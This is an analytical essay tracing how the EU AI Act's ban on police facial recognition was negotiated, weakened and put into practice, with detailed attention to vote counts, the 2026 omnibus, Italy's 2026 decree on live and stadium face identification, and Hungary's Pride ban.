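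On 14 June members kept the ban by 335 votes to 235, according to a press report by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), record that Parliament approved the text but give no figures for individual amendments. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso also report that members rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an EPP paragraph for the preamble arguing that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. The two results are at least consistent, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* also reports that every EPP amendment of this kind failed. After the vote, Benifei criticised the EPP for going against the committee compromise.

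The campaign tried to go beyond the committee text but failed. In *Amendment 1*, Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023) proposed to ban AI systems for remotely "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour" of people in public. They argued that such software taught people to conform, falsely reported many who had done nothing wrong and did not help the police. More than sixty members signed the amendment, from the Greens, the Left, the Socialists, Renew and the unaffiliated. Neither Lagodinsky nor van Sparrentak signed, perhaps because they had negotiated the compromise they were asking the EPP to respect.

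The subject was somewhat urgent because France had approved algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, which 41 members of Parliament had opposed in a letter. But the amendment failed by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, as Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) reported. It would have passed if 15 of the members who voted against it had voted for it.

The broad wording may not have helped. It applied to any operator and any purpose, even if the system did not single anyone out. It would therefore have covered software that monitors a group's behaviour to warn a railway company of a dangerous crush on a platform. A ban limited to systems that flag individuals as suspicious would have been closer to the harm that Breyer described, and easier to defend.

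Parliament passed the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) announced that members had voted "to fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". The text fell short of the group's own definition of a full ban, because the group's campaign page had also asked for a ban on cameras that monitor people's movements. Breyer was more accurate that day, calling the ban on live facial recognition a historic success but admitting defeat on behaviour monitoring.

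### The December trilogue

Negotiations with the governments began that same evening. Renew's negotiator, Svenja Hahn, had warned at the campaigners' event that the member states wanted these tools for what they called "good causes". She said only Germany opposed them, because its governing parties had written that position into their coalition agreement. Reclaim Your Face had noticed that, within governments, home affairs ministers were more permissive than justice ministers.

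The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. The table compares the deal with Parliament's position, based on Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Provisional deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned | Police may search for certain victims and serious-crime suspects, and use it to prevent terrorism |
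| Retrospective identification | Banned, except for serious crime with court approval | Police may make targeted searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | Banned | Banned for traits such as race, religion and sexual orientation |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education |
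| Indiscriminate collection of faces for databases | Banned | Banned |

The talks were closed, so outsiders cannot tell which concession secured which gain, but the overall exchange is clear enough. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification and its ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. It kept several prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed, most of which interior ministers had less reason to oppose. For live identification by police, the deal largely restored the Commission's three groups of exceptions.

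Not even all the announced terms survived the drafting. Patrick Breyer reported in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the limit to serious offences had since disappeared. The Pirates later complained that police could run facial recognition on CCTV recordings "even for petty offences". If so, governments had also won back much of what the EPP had conceded in May on retrospective searches.

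At the campaigners' event, several participants had promised not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Whether they broke that promise depends on the meaning of the phrase, which had long been ambiguous. The deal banned live biometric identification by police, but with exceptions that Breyer thought would effectively remove the ban.

### The vote of March 2024

The group and its Pirate members judged the outcome very differently. In the Greens/EFA (2024) press release, Lagodinsky called the law a "quantum leap". He conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but said the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. Van Sparrentak called the law a historic milestone and did not mention facial recognition.

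The same day, the European Pirates announced that their members would vote against it. Breyer said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance but was "ending up legitimising it". Kolaja blamed the national governments for inserting the rules on biometric cameras. He was glad of the safeguards he had won for students monitored by software during online exams, but thought the negatives outweighed them.

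Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Of the Greens/EFA members, 58 voted for it, six voted against and eight did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The six votes against are consistent with the Pirates' announcement that Breyer, Kolaja and their colleagues would reject the text. The Left, which had split between opposing and abstaining in committee, voted 21 to 4 against it.

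The group had a reasonable case for voting yes, because the law covered far more than cameras and rejecting it would have lost the new prohibitions along with the exceptions. But the prohibitions did not depend on the group's votes. If all 58 of its members who voted yes had voted no, the law would still have passed by 465 votes to 104.

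## Checking the law against the demand

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 bans police from using live identification in places open to the public, except for three purposes, and then only under a series of conditions. The ban remains absolute in any member state that doesn't pass a law allowing these exceptions.

### Live identification by police

The Act permits live identification where it is strictly necessary:

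- to find specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or any missing person;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence in Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

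The negotiators narrowed the exception for suspects, by far the widest in the Commission's draft. Annex II lists 16 types of offence instead of 32, and the sentence threshold rose from three years to four. The list no longer includes swindling and product piracy, but it still includes drug trafficking and environmental crime. Elsewhere the law is looser than the draft. Police may search for missing adults as well as children, and a terrorist attack no longer has to be imminent for the exception to apply.

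To run a live search lawfully, a police force depends on five things:

1. **A national law.** The government must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, and can make the conditions stricter.
2. **Preparation.** The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. **Approval.** A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, on objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. The approval has to limit the time, the area and the people sought.
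4. **An emergency procedure.** Police may start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
5. **Reporting.** Police must notify each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. Both report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals.

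Under the second condition, police register the system, not each search, in a database section that the public cannot see. Greens/EFA described this condition as registering each use in a public database, which makes the law sound more open than it is.

The group also doubted that the exception for suspects was narrow. It pointed out that more than 6,000 people suspected of such offences were wanted under European Arrest Warrants in 2021. The average was about 220 per member state. The figure leaves out suspects wanted only in their own country, and it presumably includes some whom police could find without a camera.

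The Act does not limit how many people one request can cover. If police put all 6,000 on a single watchlist, and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a station with 100,000 travellers a day would produce about 600 false alerts daily. But a judge who followed the Act could hardly approve such a list, because police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They should therefore need some reason to expect each suspect at that station.

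The figure is better evidence of how often police could make requests. With so many eligible suspects, police in a large city might nearly always have grounds for another request, so the exception is much broader for other travellers than for the person on the watchlist.

### The rest of the checklist

The table compares Parliament's position with the final law. It adds a row for face databases, which the Commission's draft had left alone.

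| Question | Parliament, June 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which actors does the ban on live identification bind? | Anyone | Police and those acting for them |
| Does it cover live or retrospective identification? | Both | Live only; retrospective systems are high-risk |
| Which exceptions does it allow? | None for live use; retrospective searches for serious crime with court approval | Three purposes for live use, if national law allows them |
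| Does it ban categorisation? | Yes, by sensitive or protected traits | Only to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| Does it ban emotion recognition? | In policing, border management, workplaces and education | In workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Does it ban behavioural surveillance? | No | No |
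| Does it ban indiscriminate collection of faces for databases? | Yes | Yes, from the internet or CCTV footage |

A football club that scans faces at its gates for its own purposes falls outside the ban on live identification, as it did in the Commission's draft. Its system counts as high-risk, and the EU's general data protection law already forbids most processing of biometric data to identify people. But that law also has exceptions, and the campaign had wanted a simpler rule.

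Article 26(10) governs retrospective searches by police. Each search must be linked to a crime, a genuine threat of one or a specific missing person, so police cannot go through footage just to see who was there. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. The offence does not have to be serious, so the Pirates' complaint about petty offences was justified.

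Police need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective can run a still of an unknown robber through a database without approval, but needs it to trace a known suspect through a city's recordings. This distinction is sensible because the second search reveals far more about someone's life, but the rule is much weaker than the prohibition Breyer proposed in 2022.

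The ban on categorisation omits gender, health and disability, which forty MEPs had asked the Commission in April 2021 to include. It also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data. On emotion recognition, Greens/EFA regretted that police could still use AI to guess who was telling the truth.

The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) leave room for behavioural surveillance. In one example, a supermarket or bank uses cameras to detect suspicious customers and conclude that someone is about to commit a robbery. The Commission does not consider this a breach of the ban on emotion recognition if the operator has sufficient safeguards and does not track its staff. On its campaign page, the group had asked the EU to prohibit something close to this.

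None of these rules applies to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. An intelligence service scanning a square for terrorists would not need the approval that Article 5 requires of police doing the same. If police later used the same system to look for ordinary suspects, the Act would apply to that use.

### The 2026 omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules, which would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to its press release, members wanted the duties for biometric systems and police AI to apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026.

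The delay would not affect the ban on live identification, which already applies, but it would postpone Article 26(10), which is one of the high-risk duties. Until that article applies, police who search recordings must follow data protection law and any national rules, but not the Act's own requirements for approval and reporting. The 2024 text already gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance.

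Members also wanted Article 5 to prohibit "nudifier" systems, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition would not cover systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images.

Reopening Article 5 also gave members a chance to challenge the police exceptions. In the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a collection of amendments that members tabled in committee that February, Pernando Barrena Arza of the Left proposed to ban live identification by police outright and to delete the paragraphs of safeguards that a full ban would make unnecessary. He signed these amendments alone, although he and three colleagues had tabled a ban on sexualised images on behalf of their whole group.

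In the same collection, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate, and van Sparrentak proposed a new prohibition on nudifiers on behalf of Greens/EFA. Their proposal left the exceptions for live identification unchanged. Two years earlier, the group had promised to keep opposing live identification whatever the AI Act allowed. Its members may have thought a new vote would fail or encourage others to loosen the article.

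### Italy's decree

Until 2026, the argument over the exceptions was mostly about what governments might do. Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights organisation, wrote in March that retrospective identification was the only kind that could be used in Italy. On 10 June the government approved a first draft of a decree that would also let police identify people live. Ministers gave it final approval on 4 August, and it entered into force on 30 September as Legislative Decree 160, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

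Article 8 lets police use live identification to prevent specific threats, such as a terrorist attack, and to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial Recognition* describes the procedure in the version approved in August. A provincial police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of a central service applies to the public prosecutor for authorisation, which must define the area and the people sought. It lasts up to 15 days, and the prosecutor can extend it by another 15.

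At a station as busy as Berlin's Südkreuz, with 106,000 passengers a day, one authorisation could cover about 3.2 million journeys past the cameras in 30 days. The same commuters would make many of those journeys, and the system would scan their faces every morning.

In an emergency, police can start a search after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Police may compare faces only with a database built for that search, and they must delete the database when the authorisation expires.

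The decree also uses the AI Act's third exception. Police can use live identification to locate fugitives and people against whom there is sufficient evidence of certain offences, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. The June draft left the decision in criminal proceedings to a judge, according to Cimmarusti's *Security with AI*.

Letting the prosecutor authorise preventive searches is legally risky. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure an independent judge gives such authorisation, because the prosecutor represents one side. In a 2021 Estonian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to phone records. That ruling concerned investigations into past crimes, so it does not settle who should approve a search for a missing child. But a defendant identified under Article 8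 would have a serious argument that no independent authority had approved the search.

The data protection authority found a different weakness in the rule that police without authorisation must switch the system off and delete what it has produced, which exempts data lawfully obtained "on another legal basis". In its favourable but conditional opinion of 14 July, the authority warned that such a vague exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards. It asked for a legal definition of when police could keep data, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the August text still had none.

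The exception comes from the AI Act, whose preamble exempts from deletion any input that police acquired lawfully under other legislation. This is reasonable for ordinary CCTV footage, which would have existed without a live search. The Italian government adopted the exception without saying which data it covers.

### Faces at the stadium

Article 10 provoked more protest. It covers facial recognition on recordings from places and events with particular public order needs, such as stadiums. Under the June draft, police could store for seven days the biometric data of everyone who entered. They could run facial recognition only after a crime or attempted crime, only to identify people already under suspicion, and only after enough delay that it did not amount to live identification.

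Opposition parties spoke of a "police state" and argued that EU law did not allow police to retain biometric data before a crime had taken place. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data in public, and announced an urgent question to the Commission. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) also reports the government's answer that collection and recognition are separate stages and that biometric processing begins only after an offence.

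The data protection authority wanted the text to make this explicit and thought the definition of the places was too broad. At a briefing on 30 July, a Commission spokesperson said there was "a clear prohibition" on using AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the spokesperson also said the Commission did not have all the facts to judge the Italian case in advance. The spokesperson was restating the law, and the headlines about an EU veto exaggerated the remarks.

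Government sources replied that Italy would continue to comply with the AI Act and with constitutional guarantees. Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi had said in June that there would be "no generalised Big Brother". A committee of the lower house postponed its vote after Forza Italia, one of the governing parties, objected. Other committees gave favourable opinions but asked the government to consider separating image recording more clearly from image analysis.

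Ministers then changed the disputed clause. According to Studio Cataldi's summary, the published decree lets police link images of faces to the identity data on people's tickets. The data is automatically deleted after seven days, and police can still use facial recognition only after a crime. A sold-out stadium with 60,000 seats could therefore leave police with images of 60,000 named people for a week, nearly all of them not suspected of any crime.

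The government's distinction matters because a photograph can't be searched by face until someone turns it into a template. Deleting footage after a week also prevents it from being pooled over months. But the system has to record everyone to be useful later, and the names are already attached. Even if Article 10 complies with the AI Act, it is close to what the campaign meant by mass surveillance.

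In the June draft, an officer appointed by the local police chief decided whether to run a retrospective search under Article 10. This may be compatible with Article 26(10) if the search is the first identification of a suspect, since the Act then requires no approval. Other searches would need a decision by a court or an authority subject to judicial review. If the high-risk duties took effect on Parliament's date, Italy's police could use the new system for 14 months before that requirement applied.

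It is less clear how far Italy has used live identification in practice. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, wrote of a "deployment" on 1 October. The decree made live searches lawful from 30 September, but that does not prove that any police force has carried them out, or on what scale.

### Hungary and banned assemblies

In March 2025, by contrast, Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that breached the country's child protection law, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride, and extended police use of facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned event. The state already held the millions of face templates that Ragazzi and colleagues had described in 2021.

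Live use against marchers would plainly break Article 5, because attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and the penalty was a fine. If police compared recordings with the database afterwards, the ban on live identification would not apply. The Act still counts a search as live after a short delay, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long that delay can be.

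Fear of identification can keep people away from a march whether the police run a biometric search during the march or the following week. Parliament's 2023 position would have banned both searches, since attending a march is not a serious crime. The final law is clear only about the live search. This is the strongest argument for the campaign's view that a ban on live identification was not enough.

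### A limit or a template?

The final text did not settle whether governments would use Article 5 as the "instruction manual" Greens/EFA had mentioned. Legally, the article only restricts the police, as the Commission's draft did. A government that wants live identification must now meet a fixed list of conditions.

Italy's experience suggests that these limits have some effect. The Commission, the data protection authority and the opposition could all compare the draft with an EU text, and ministers revised it within days of the protests. Specialists also checked the draft against Italian law. In *Relazione per l'audizione*, a lawyer's submission to the parliamentary committees, Micozzi (2026) found that it did not fully meet the criteria parliament had set when it delegated the task to the government.

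But the government presented the decree as bringing Italian law into line with the AI Act, which does not require any country to permit live identification. Italy could have left Article 8 out and still complied. The government adopted the Act's purposes and emergency procedure, and could describe a new police power as implementing European rules. The campaign had feared this outcome. Ministers might still have sought the same power without the Act, perhaps with fewer conditions.

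The annual reports that national authorities must send to the Commission should give a better idea of how the limits work. If Italian prosecutors approve a few searches a year for abducted children, the safeguards will have done much of what the EPP promised. Hundreds of consecutive 15-day authorisations for the same stations would support Breyer's warning that exceptional uses soon become normal.
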